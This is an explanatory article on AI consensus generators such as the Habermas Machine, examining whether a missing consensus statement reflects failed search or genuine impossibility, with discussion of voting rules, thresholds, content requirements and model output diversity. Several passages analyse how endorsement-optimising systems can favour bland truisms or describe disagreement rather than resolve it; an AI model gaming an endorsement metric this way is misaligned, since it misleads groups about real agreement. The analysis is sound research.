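# Failed search or genuine impossibility: how to interpret a missing consensus statement

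## What a consensus generator does and how it can fail

A consensus generator is a computer system that takes the written opinions of a divided group and produces a short statement for the whole group to endorse. Current versions use large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version from the AI laboratory DeepMind, which was tested on small groups of British participants with questions such as whether to tax sugary drinks. Its successor, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public deliberation. Its designers hope it will be used in citizens' assemblies, contract negotiations and conflict resolution.

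These systems often fail to produce full agreement. In the 2022 tests, the best model found a statement that every member supported in about 41% of the rounds that began with a divided group. In the other rounds, at least one person rejected every statement. The system may have missed a statement that everyone would have accepted, or no such statement may have existed, in which case a better system would also have failed. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The first calls for more searching, and the second for a majority vote, a change to the question or a report of the disagreement.

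### The Habermas Machine step by step

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. A typical group had five members and spent about 15 minutes on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. Participants do not talk to one another at any stage.
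2. A language model with 70 billion parameters receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidates. This model is the generator. Its designers trained it on statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality.
3. A smaller model, the endorsement predictor, takes one participant's opinion and one candidate and outputs a score for how much that participant would agree. Repeating this for all 16 candidates gives a predicted ranking for each person.
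4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, keeps one candidate and drops the other 15.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four statements, which go to the group. Participants rate each one on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and also rank the four. The Schulze method, now working on real rankings, picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine runs again with the critiques added, the group rates and ranks the revised statements, and each participant says whether the first winner or the revised one is better.

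The Schulze method compares every pair of statements by counting how many people rank each above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins outright. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The method then compares chains of pairwise wins and judges each chain by its weakest win. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is a real risk when one model writes all the statements.

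Each phase generates 64 candidates, 16 for each of four statements, and the group reads only four of them. The predictor's scores alone eliminate the other 60. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) ask whether 16 samples and then four statements are enough to find common ground, and what "enough" would mean when the supply of possible statements is practically infinite.

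### Every run ends with a winner

The procedure has no output for "nothing acceptable exists". A ranking of four statements has a top choice even when the person ranking them dislikes all four, and the Schulze method, with a tie-break where necessary, always picks a winner from a set of rankings. The endorsement ratings in step 5 do record dislike, but Tessler and colleagues used those ratings to evaluate the machine and chose the winning statement by rank alone.

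The predictor has the same blind spot, for a mathematical reason. Its designers trained it on comparisons between pairs of statements, using the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(*s*) is the score of statement *s* for a given person, the model puts the probability that this person prefers *s* to *t* at

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*s*) − *r*(*t*)))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the comparisons cannot fix any score as the point where acceptance begins. The training also included a secondary signal from quality ratings, but people can find a statement well written and still reject it. The 2022 system's training data also lost the information about where acceptance begins, because Bakker and colleagues converted each participant's ratings of six candidates into 15 pairwise comparisons and discarded the ties. A participant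 who answered "strongly disagree" six times produced only ties and so contributed nothing to the predictor.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects on political grounds that the design rules out a deliberation that ends without explicit agreement, or with the discovery that the parties' positions are irreconcilable. He is right about the form of the output, since a run always ends with a winning text, but the objection is too strong as a claim about the participants, who remain free to disagree with that text. An explainer titled *Habermas Machine* describes a session on compulsory voting from the paper's supplement, in which four of five participants ended up opposed to fining people who do not vote and the fifth still dissented. A group with no dissenter would also have received a single group statement. Bakker and colleagues had already warned that someone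 could present such a statement as a unanimous view.

Tessler and colleagues give a partial answer when they say that a group statement need not express a single position and that people may endorse one as a form of "settled disagreement". A text that sets out both sides could therefore win if people ranked it highly enough, but this would not mean that the machine had looked for a common position and established that there was none.

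Adding rounds does not supply the missing output either. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the general recipe as a generator, a predictor and a simulated election, repeated until a predetermined stopping point, such as a fixed number of critique rounds. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform with no automatic stopping point. AI agents write and rank statements on behalf of absent users, and the platform uses the Schulze method to recompute the winner whenever an agent joins or a user edits something. It labels the current winner the consensus statement.

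### Failed search and genuine impossibility

Whether an acceptable statement exists depends on the group and the issue, and the question has no answer until someone sets an endorsement threshold and a content requirement. The endorsement threshold is how much endorsement a statement needs, and from whom, to count as accepted. The content requirement is the least a statement must say about the issue to count as an answer; without one, a group could "agree" on a sentence that says nothing.

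Let *e*ᵢ(*s*) be the rating that person *i* would give statement *s* on reading it. For a group of *n* people, the set of acceptable statements is then

*A* = { *s* : *s* meets the content requirement, and *e*₁(*s*), …, *e*ₙ(*s*) meet the threshold }.

Bakker and colleagues counted support as unanimous when every participant at least "somewhat agreed". On a scale where 5 means "somewhat agree", the lowest of the *n* ratings must therefore be 5 or more.

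The definition uses the ratings people *would* give, so *A* can include statements nobody has written yet. *A* can also change over time, so any claim about it applies to a group at a given moment. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often shifted their positions during the process, and might have accepted a statement at the end that they would have rejected at the start.

*Genuine impossibility* means that *A* is empty. *Failed search* means that *A* has at least one member but the system did not return one. The generator may never write an acceptable statement. The predictor may rank an acceptable statement below a rival, so that no participant reads it. Or the group may read it and the voting rule may select a different one. Suppose that four of five people strongly agree with statement X and the fifth disagrees, while all five somewhat agree with statement Y. Four people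 rank X above Y, so X wins, even if the threshold is unanimity and only Y meets it.

A failed search is easier to demonstrate than a genuine impossibility. To show that *A* has a member, one only needs to find a statement whose ratings from the group meet the threshold, though people might not give the same ratings again. (Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every candidate twice to check this.) To show that *A* is empty, one has to rule out every possible statement, and each rejection rules out only one. Limiting the length of statements makes their number finite, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words still yields 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words. Nearly all of these are gibberish, yet the sensible ones are still far too many for anyone to rate.

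A failed run of the Habermas Machine is even weaker evidence that consensus is impossible than the number of candidates suggests. The machine generates 64 candidates in a phase, but people reject at most four of them. The rest are eliminated because a predictor ranks them below other candidates, which doesn't show that anyone would refuse them.

Rejections can still be evidence that no consensus statement exists, and a long run of them from a good generator should make us less hopeful of finding one. But proving that none exists requires a reason that rules out all possible statements at once. The next two cases differ in this respect.

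### Smoking in the home, and a split of 100 units

Bakker and colleagues report four participants' opinions on whether smoking should be banned in the home. Participant 1 said no, because nobody could police a ban, but wanted constant encouragement not to smoke, especially near children. Participant 2 said no, because the government has no business in people's homes. Participant 3 said yes, because smoking burdens the health service and should be banned everywhere. Participant 4 said no, because the home is private, but made an exception for smoking around children. Several models then wrote candidate consensus statements, and the participants rated them. Three of the candidates were rated as follows.

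| Candidate, in short | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban smoking in public places but not in the home, which is private | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Somewhat disagree | Strongly agree |
| Ban it in the home if children are present | Neutral | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
| Ban it in the home, for reasons of cost, health, addiction and child protection | Disagree | Somewhat disagree | Agree | Somewhat disagree |

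The first candidate is the best of them, and it misses unanimity by one person. Participant 3 stands two steps short of "somewhat agree".

The record does not show whether a better statement existed. The best candidate doesn't mention getting people to smoke less, which participants 1 and 3 both asked for, or children, whom participants 1 and 4 both mentioned. An obvious next attempt would exempt the home from a legal ban but commit the government to a serious campaign against smoking, above all around children. Participant 3 might have accepted that, or might have refused anything short of a ban. In the second case, participant 2 would probably have refused any statement that participant 3 accepted.

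The written opinions did not reliably predict which statements participants would accept. Participant 2 wanted the government out of the home entirely but agreed with a ban where children are present. Participant 4 had proposed such an exception but was neutral about it. Anyone deducing from the four opinions which statements were acceptable would have got both responses wrong.

Suppose two people, A and B, have to divide 100 units of something. A statement counts as an answer only if it names a split, and the threshold is that both people accept it. A accepts any split that gives A at least 60 units, and B accepts any split that gives A at most 50. No split can meet the threshold, because A can't receive both at least 60 units and at most 50.

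Here *A*, the set of acceptable statements, is empty. No search was needed to show this, because the argument covers every split, including those nobody has proposed. The argument works because the example gives a complete rule for what each person accepts, which the smoking record lacks. It also assumes that wording makes no difference and that the parties cannot bargain over anything else. If B could offer A a favour in exchange for ten units, the proof would no longer hold.

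### A different kind of impossibility

The well-known impossibility theorems of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, concern a different kind of impossibility. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: it must respect unanimous preferences, order any two options using only how people order those two, and not make one person a dictator. This limits voting rules but leaves open whether a particular group has an option that all its members can live with.

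Neither kind of impossibility implies the other. Three people might each accept any of three statements while their rankings of those statements form a cycle. This is a standard illustration of Arrow's difficulty, yet all three statements are acceptable to everyone. In the 100-unit case, making A the dictator would avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem and produce a decision, but B would still find that decision unacceptable.

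More fundamentally, a ranking doesn't show which options a person would accept. If A's minimum drops from 60 units to 50, both people still rank all the splits the same way, because A still prefers more units and B still prefers A to have fewer. But an even split is now acceptable to both, when before no split was. Since the rankings are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only rankings can tell them apart.

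This also applies to theorems with positive conclusions. Chooi and colleagues propose to select statements from the "proportional veto core", which consists of the statements that no coalition can block. For example, a coalition with 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it, measured by the distribution from which the system samples. They prove that, with a little slack in this condition, the core is never empty, whatever people's preferences. In the 100-unit case, A and B are each half of the group, so each can block any split that is worse for them than more than half of the alternatives. If all 101 whole-number splits are equally likely, A blocks every split that gives A 49 units or less, and B blocks every split that gives A 51 or more. The even split is the only member of the core, but A would reject it.

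## Endorsement thresholds and content requirements

Three of the four participants in the smoking example endorsed the best candidate, which would ban smoking in public places but not in the home. The candidate passes if at least 75% must endorse it, but fails if the threshold is 80% or unanimity. The result also depends on which rating counts as an endorsement. If participants must "agree" rather than "somewhat agree", participant 1 no longer counts as endorsing it and support falls to half. Group membership matters too, because without participant 3 the same candidate has unanimous support.

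So the claim that there is no acceptable statement about smoking in the home is neither true nor false until someone specifies the group, the endorsement threshold and the content requirement.

### Kinds of threshold

Unanimity gives every participant a veto. A supermajority rule requires only a fixed share of the whole group, such as 75%, so a statement can pass even if every member of a minority group rejects it. To guard against this, some systems sort participants into opinion groups and check for a majority within each one. Others calculate a bridging score, which is high only when people who usually disagree support the same statement.

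A widely used bridging score comes from Polis, an online platform where participants submit short comments and vote on one another's. Software then sorts the participants into groups that vote alike. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, calls the score group-informed consensus. If *A*g is the number of people in group *g* who agree with a comment, and *N*g is the number in that group who voted on it, the score is the product over all groups of

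(*A*g + 1) / (*N*g + 2).

Each factor estimates the probability that a member of that group agrees. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and they keep a handful of votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. The Project multiplies the factors so that one small group united in opposition can prevent a high score, even if all the other groups unanimously support the comment. If a group has three members and all three vote against a comment, their factor is 1/5, so the comment can't score above 0.2 however the other groups vote.

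Another common bridging score is the level of support in the least supportive group. The following invented example compares the rules for 100 people, 80 in group A and 20 in group B.

| Statement | Endorse in A | Endorse in B | Overall support | Least supportive group | Group-informed consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 76 | 4 | 80% | 20% | 0.21 |
| Q | 52 | 13 | 65% | 65% | 0.41 |
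| R | 80 | 11 | 91% | 55% | 0.54 |

None of the three statements has unanimous support. P and R pass a 75% supermajority, while Q and R have a majority in both groups. If Q were the only statement anyone could write, the group would have a consensus under the rule requiring a majority in both groups, but a genuine impossibility under the 75% rule. Which statement is best also depends on the bridging score used. Q has the higher minimum, but R has the higher product because group A's full support makes up for weaker support in group B.

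The choice between the minimum and the product may matter less in real data than in the table. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the two scores track each other closely in Polis conversations with two opinion groups.

Polis uses its bridging score to rank comments. A bridging score becomes a threshold only when someone adds a cut-off. Because Polis multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups, a fixed cut-off gets stricter as the number of groups grows. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The clustering software determines the number of groups, so it affects how hard it is to reach consensus.

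Taking the minimum has a similar drawback, since adding a group can lower the minimum but never raise it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a way round this in work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The researchers counted a statement as possible common ground if its lowest agreement across a list of demographic groups exceeded a cut-off, or if it did well on a score borrowed from Community Notes, X's fact-checking system. That score infers raters' leanings from their ratings.

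These rules are also points on a continuum. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) gives a formula that slides between them. It weights the agreement *a*ⱼ in each segment of the public by

e^(α(*b* − *a*ⱼ)) · *s*ⱼ^β,

where *b* is the lowest agreement in any segment and *s*ⱼ is the size of the segment. With α at 0 and β at 1, the result is overall agreement. As α grows and β falls to 0, the least supportive segment comes to decide everything. Choosing α means choosing how far a majority's support can make up for a minority's opposition, and no amount of data about ratings can settle that.

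### Percentages in Delphi panels

Researchers who run Delphi studies have had to set numerical thresholds for consensus. A Delphi study asks a panel of experts to rate statements over two or more rounds, usually anonymously, and shows them how the others answered between rounds. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 such studies and found that 81% defined consensus as a percentage of the panel in agreement. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, the protocol for a Norwegian Delphi study, lists 70%, 75% and 80% as the common cut-offs in the health sciences. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* cites a review of 100 randomly chosen Delphi studies in which the median cut-off was 75%. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, mentions one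 review in which cut-offs ranged from 20% to 100%, although 60% or more was usual.

Panels tend to give little reason for the threshold they choose. *Lung Ultrasound-Guided Non-Fiberobronchoscopic Bronchoalveolar Lavage for Neonatal Atelectatic Pulmonary Disease Treatment*, a clinical guideline, treats 70% as generally sufficient but requires more than 85% to give its recommendations greater authority. A statement with 80% support would have met all three common cut-offs, but this panel would have classed it as "no consensus" after the third round.

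It also matters when researchers set the threshold, because someone who has already seen the ratings can choose one that produces or rules out consensus. In one of the reviews that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* covers, 88.9% of authors had defined consensus in advance. In three others, the share was between 43% and 47%.

Even a fixed percentage means little unless readers know which answers the researchers counted as agreement. Lange and colleagues showed this in an experiment, described by Schifano and Niederberger, that applied the same 75% cut-off to rating scales of three, five and nine points. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. The scales also differed in how many of their points counted towards consensus, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scale length.

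### Unanimity and rating noise

A threshold below 100% has a practical advantage in large groups. If each of *n* people independently endorses a good statement with probability *p*, the probability that all of them endorse it is *pⁿ*, which shrinks quickly as the group grows.

| Group size | All endorse, if *p* = 0.9 | At least 75% endorse, if *p* = 0.9 | *p* needed for an even chance of unanimity |
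| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 0.87 |
| 12 | 28% | 97% | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 0.986 |

Under the 75% rule, larger groups more reliably pass a statement that each member has a 90% chance of endorsing (*p* = 0.9) and reject one with *p* = 0.7. The chance that the second statement passes falls from 53% in a group of five to 22% in a group of 50. If the rule is unanimity, a large group rejects nearly every statement.

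The implication for consensus depends on where the missing 10% comes from. If one person in ten firmly rejects the statement, a group of 50 will almost always include someone who does, and the statement really is unacceptable to that group under unanimity. But perhaps all 50 would accept the statement on a careful reading, and each has a one-in-ten chance of rating it too low through haste or a misread word. Then, 99.5% of the time, the group will appear to reject a statement that everyone accepts. This is an unusual kind of failed search, because the system wrote the right statement and showed it to the group, but the ratings didn't show that everyone accepted it. To allow for such cases, the rating that a person "would give" has to mean their typical rating over repeated readings.

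Asking everyone again helps to show whether dissent is noise or conviction. In a group of 50, the five or so dissenters will mostly be different people the second time if the dissent is noise, and will be the same people if it is conviction. Asking only the dissenters again is a worse test because it puts pressure on them and corrects mistaken rejections but not mistaken endorsements.

Mistaken endorsements can produce a false consensus too. If five people rated statements by tossing a coin, all five would endorse a given statement 3% of the time, and at least one of four statements would pass in 12% of groups.

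The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. If an ambiguous word misleads everyone at once, errors cluster in some statements and leave more of the others error-free. Unanimity is then more likely than the table indicates, but its probability can't exceed 90% when *p* = 0.9.

The figure of 0.9 is an illustration, not a measurement of how consistently people rate. Delphi research offers some indirect evidence on consistency because panellists rate the same item more than once. In work summarised by Schifano and Niederberger, Barrios and colleagues found that panellists were more likely to move towards the group's view when feedback showed agreement above 75%. Meijering and Tobi found that experts changed their answers less often when they could see their own previous ones, but did not detect an effect on final consensus. A second Delphi rating therefore reflects memory and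 social influence as well as noise. To isolate the noise, researchers need people to rate the same statement twice without learning anything in between.

### Statements that say nothing

Without a content requirement, the opposite error appears. The set of acceptable statements is practically never empty, because one truism is enough, and a system that may return a truism will never have to report an impossibility. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the example "the wage should be fair". Someone who wants a $30 minimum wage and someone who wants no minimum wage can both endorse that, since each has a view of what is fair.

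Agora is a training tool for finding consensus. In its trial, 44 American students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. A language model used interviews with 90 people to predict how much each would support a draft. The students could revise as often as they liked, and those whose proposals had the most predicted support earned a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while a control group saw only how the predicted support was distributed.

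Mean predicted support rose from about 50% to roughly 70–75% in both conditions. Statements from the students who heard reasons averaged 0.46 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). One control student described adding words that "mask the meaning of the statement itself".

This is good evidence that support and quality can diverge, but weaker evidence that vagueness wins support. The two conditions hardly differed in specificity, with averages of 1.68 and 1.57 out of 3. Most of the gap came from whether a statement acknowledged other perspectives. The interviewees also didn't rate any of the drafts. The model's predictions matched their known positions on the two original policies 82% of the time, but it may overestimate people's support for empty phrases.

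Human ratings suggest that vagueness is a poor tactic on average. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* ranks collective statements on each topic from least to most ambiguous and compares participants' ratings of them on a seven-point scale. Highly ambiguous statements did not win over initial opponents, and they made initial supporters less enthusiastic. In the Polis data, such statements also failed to win over opponents.

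So the claim that a vague statement nearly always wins is too strong. But a search without a content requirement still has a problem, because a single truism can fill the set regardless of how ambiguous statements perform on average. Lost enthusiasm doesn't count against a statement under most thresholds either, since a supporter who moves from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" still endorses it. Ambiguous proposals also differ from truisms because opponents can worry about the reading they dislike.

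The danger probably grows with the size of the group. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements, even though the Habermas Machine wrote informative ones for groups of up to five. Requiring unanimity would also favour bland statements as groups grow, because each additional person might object to a substantive proposal, but almost nobody would object to "the wage should be fair".

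### Requiring an answer

To measure how much a statement commits to, Ravi and colleagues adapted a scale that a political scientist had developed for coding statutes.

| Specificity | What the statement contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No policy content | "Hiring should be fair to everyone" |
| 1 | A direction only | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2 | At least one concrete parameter | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
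| 3 | Several parameters, often linked | A rise to $18, paid for by a tax on the top 1%, with stipends for small businesses |

They applied the scale after the students had finished, so it did not stop anyone from submitting an empty statement. A consensus generator could use the scale to discard candidates below, say, level 2 before the group votes. A language model could do the scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed closely with two human coders on specificity (Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). But the comparison covered only 12 statements, and the coders had used the same 12 to refine the instructions.

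The overall quality score from the same rubric would make a bad filter. For a valid statement, it averages three parts, each rescaled to 0–1: specificity (*S*, out of 3), justification (*J*, out of 2) and acknowledgement of other perspectives (*P*, 0 or 1).

*Q* = ⅓ · (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*)

A statement with no policy content that gives a clear reason and acknowledges the other side scores 0.67, well above the average in either condition. "Raise the minimum wage to $15", with no reason attached, scores 0.22. Averaging lets a reason and an acknowledgment make up for missing policy content, so a content requirement must set a minimum for specificity alone.

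Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes content requirements. Each candidate statement would have to represent the main clusters of opinion, include at least one minority critique and carry a "tension" line listing unresolved conflicts of value. The framework has not yet been tested. It would make statements more faithful to the group, but an accurate summary of everyone's views may still leave the question undecided.

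One can object that any choice of content requirement, such as level 2 rather than level 1, is arbitrary. The same level may also be harder to meet on some topics than on others. Students in the Agora trial who could hear the interviewees' reasons scored 67.9 out of 100 for specificity on the minimum wage but only 44.0 on hiring, perhaps because it is more natural to give a number for a wage than for a hiring preference.

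The objection is partly right, but the question itself removes much of the arbitrariness. "Minimum wage should be raised" answers whether the wage should go up, but not what it should be. At the very least, a statement should rule out some answer that a member of the group favours. "The wage should be fair" fails this test because it rules out nothing that anyone wanted. People can still agree under this test, since they can accept a statement that rules out their first choice. But the test is weak, and any stricter requirement should depend on the purpose of the exercise. A government that is about to set a wage needs a figure, while a public consultation at an early stage may not.

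The required level of specificity remains somewhat arbitrary, but raising it can only remove statements from the acceptable set. If no statement at level 1 or above is acceptable, then none at level 2 or above is, so a claim of impossibility is most informative when the requirement is weak. An acceptable level 3 statement also meets the weaker requirements, so a claim of consensus is most informative when the requirement is strict. To make the choice of level matter less, a system could report how specific the agreement was, for instance that the group accepted a rise in the minimum wage but rejected every candidate that named a figure.

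The same logic applies to the percentage of people who must endorse a statement and to the rating that counts as an endorsement, but not to comparisons between different kinds of threshold. In the example with 100 people, P passes the supermajority rule and fails the majority-in-every-group rule, while Q does the reverse, so neither rule is stricter than the other.

### Consensus as a goal

Some critics object to the aim of producing agreement. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), a paper on the Habermas Machine, Volpe argues that an artificial generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality built into it. Palomo Hernández bases a similar objection on Habermas's own theory. On his reading, Habermas holds that people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose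 their positions. This doesn't mean they should end in agreement, and Habermas allows for deliberation that ends without it. On this view, the machine's designers have mistaken a precondition of deliberation for its purpose.

Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* criticizes the experiments because their designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. This assumed that the purpose of democracy is to reach consensus.

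These critics have good reason to worry about hidden disagreement. When endorsement is the measure of success, a sentence that hides a dispute can score as well as one that resolves it. Ravi and colleagues note that broad support for a policy may rest on incompatible rationales. Two people might both endorse "companies should give local applicants a fair chance" when one expects a quota and the other expects no change. Their dispute will return when someone has to write the rule. Until then, the statement counts as a consensus, and nobody learns that a more specific one might have been impossible.

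The usual reply is that a system can report disagreement. Tessler and colleagues say that common ground may take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives the participants an agenda for a later vote or negotiation. Zaghouani's tension line would serve the same purpose. Delphi researchers already do something similar. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study with an 85% threshold, reported the items that had not reached consensus after the third round as areas of divergence.

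This reply answers the charge of concealment, but not Palomo Hernández's complaint that the participants never argue with one another. It also needs a safeguard, since everyone in the smoking group could endorse "we disagree about whether to ban smoking in the home" simply because it is true. If that counted as an acceptable statement, every divided group would have one, and consensus would again never be impossible. The part about X should therefore have to meet the content requirement on its own, and the part about Y should be recorded separately as a description that both sides recognise.

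Even then, rewarding a system for endorsement encourages it to describe a disagreement rather than try to resolve it, because describing it is easier. In the smoking example, the system could have reported the disagreement accurately without trying the compromise that might have won over participant 3.

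## Candidates never written and candidates wrongly discarded

The untried compromise on smoking was a government campaign instead of a ban in the home. The language model might never have written it, or the endorsement predictor might have discarded it before anyone read it. In both cases the group would have rejected the statements it did see, so the record would be the same.

### What a run of misses implies about the hit rate

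The hit rate, *q*, is the probability that one fresh candidate from the generator is acceptable. Each candidate misses with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* independent candidates all miss with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Nobody knows the hit rate in advance, but a run of misses puts a limit on it, because a long run would be a freak event if *q* were high. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *q* that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is then the *q* that solves (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

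*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*.

| Candidates, all rejected | Chance of this if the hit rate is 10% | 95% upper bound on the hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 66% | 53% |
| 16 | 19% | 17% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.0% |

The bound assumes that people judged all *n* candidates and that the candidates were a random sample of the generator's output. The Habermas Machine meets neither condition, because people read only the four candidates that its predictor picks out of 64. If the four were random, the hit rate could still be as high as 53% even after people rejected them all. Rejections of the predictor's top four are stronger evidence of a low hit rate than that if the predictor is good, and possibly weaker evidence if it is bad.

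Even if 100 candidates were all correctly rejected, the hit rate could still be 3%, which is low for a human drafter but quite usable for a computer. At that rate, another 150 candidates would have a 99% chance of including an acceptable one, but the difficulty would be recognising it.

### Many samples of the same idea

The hit rate depends on the generator and its instructions as well as on the group. Suppose people would accept only one framing of an issue, and the model uses that framing in 1% of its samples. A search of 16 samples will miss it 85% of the time, and a search of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Someone who listed ten framings and asked the model for a statement of each would find it within ten attempts, if the acceptable one was on the list.

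The advantage remains even if the right framing doesn't guarantee an acceptable statement. If half of the statements with the right framing are acceptable, thirty ordinary samples would include an acceptable one 14% of the time, while three statements for each of ten framings would include one 88% of the time.

The samples are statistically independent, because the model draws each one without reference to the others. But they all come from one model responding to one set of instructions, so they share the same tendencies, and the formula fails when the hit rate varies from question to question. Suppose the hit rate is 20% on half of the questions and zero on the rest, where the model never uses the framing that would work. The average hit rate is 10%, which suggests that 16 candidates should all miss 19% of the time. In fact they all miss on 51% of the questions, because drawing more samples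 doesn't help where the hit rate is zero.

### How similar the answers are

The 1% figure is invented, but language models do tend to concentrate on a few ideas when a question has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot use and sampled 50 responses per request from each model. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and scored how similar each pair was. The average similarity among one model's responses to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the same company gave the same sentence word for word.

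A similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repetition than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairs of responses to the same request that express different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess repetition remains. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their reference figure is not a matched baseline. A human baseline would be more informative, but it is hard to get. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran a pilot with crowdworkers, they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

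For a search, the number of distinct ideas matters more than their average similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. There was also a long tail of rare comparisons, including a book, an ocean and a shadow, which each appeared in seven responses (0.9%). If a group would accept only the book metaphor, 16 random responses from this pool would miss it 86% of the time. The rare comparisons came largely from five models that listed several metaphors per response, so a typical single model may offer even fewer alternatives.

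The Community Alignment study is closer to politics than the work on metaphors because it looks at values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between responses to everyday chatbot requests, and had 21 language models respond to the same requests. In their example, some users struggling with a loss would want a response that affirms their faith, while others would want secular reassurance. Participants varied widely in the values they preferred, but in English the models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive ones. On average, a set of four samples included at least one response with traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one with "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, 30% of the time. Making the models' word choice more random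 did not reliably help.

How much a batch of 16 would improve on a batch of four depends on how the blind spots are distributed. If every model had the same chance of writing a traditional response to every request, 16 samples would lack one 52% of the time, compared with 85% for four. If some combinations of model and request never produced one and the others always did, the figure for 16 would also be 85%.

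### Why models repeat themselves

One cause is the use of human preferences in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to call the more typical response more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model, one without any training on preferences, gives the text a higher probability. The researchers express this typicality bias as a reward with two main parts:

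reward = true usefulness + α · log(probability under the base model).

Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. Standard preference training maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally useful responses, the trained model then gives each one a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

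Because γ is greater than 1, common responses become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose the base model uses two equally good framings 90% and 10% of the time, and γ is 2. Squaring gives 0.81 and 0.01, so the second framing now appears only 1.2% of the time, and 16 samples will probably miss it.

This derivation doesn't apply directly to the 2022 consensus generator, which learned by imitating good examples (supervised fine-tuning). Bakker and colleagues selected statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7, and ignored the agreement ratings to keep a range of stances. That was a sensible precaution, but quality ratings may have the same bias towards the familiar.

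Imitation can also reduce variety by itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by one family of models at successive stages of training. Diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so the larger fall came during supervised fine-tuning. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites conflicting research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it.

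If people like familiar statements, the framing a consensus generator repeats most often may also be the one most likely to get everyone's agreement. Repetition does harm when that framing fails, because most of the remaining candidates use it and fail too.

### What increases variety

Asking for several different answers in one request works well in these studies. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told the model to generate four responses that represent diverse values. They did not name the values they were measuring, yet traditional and survival responses both became much more common.

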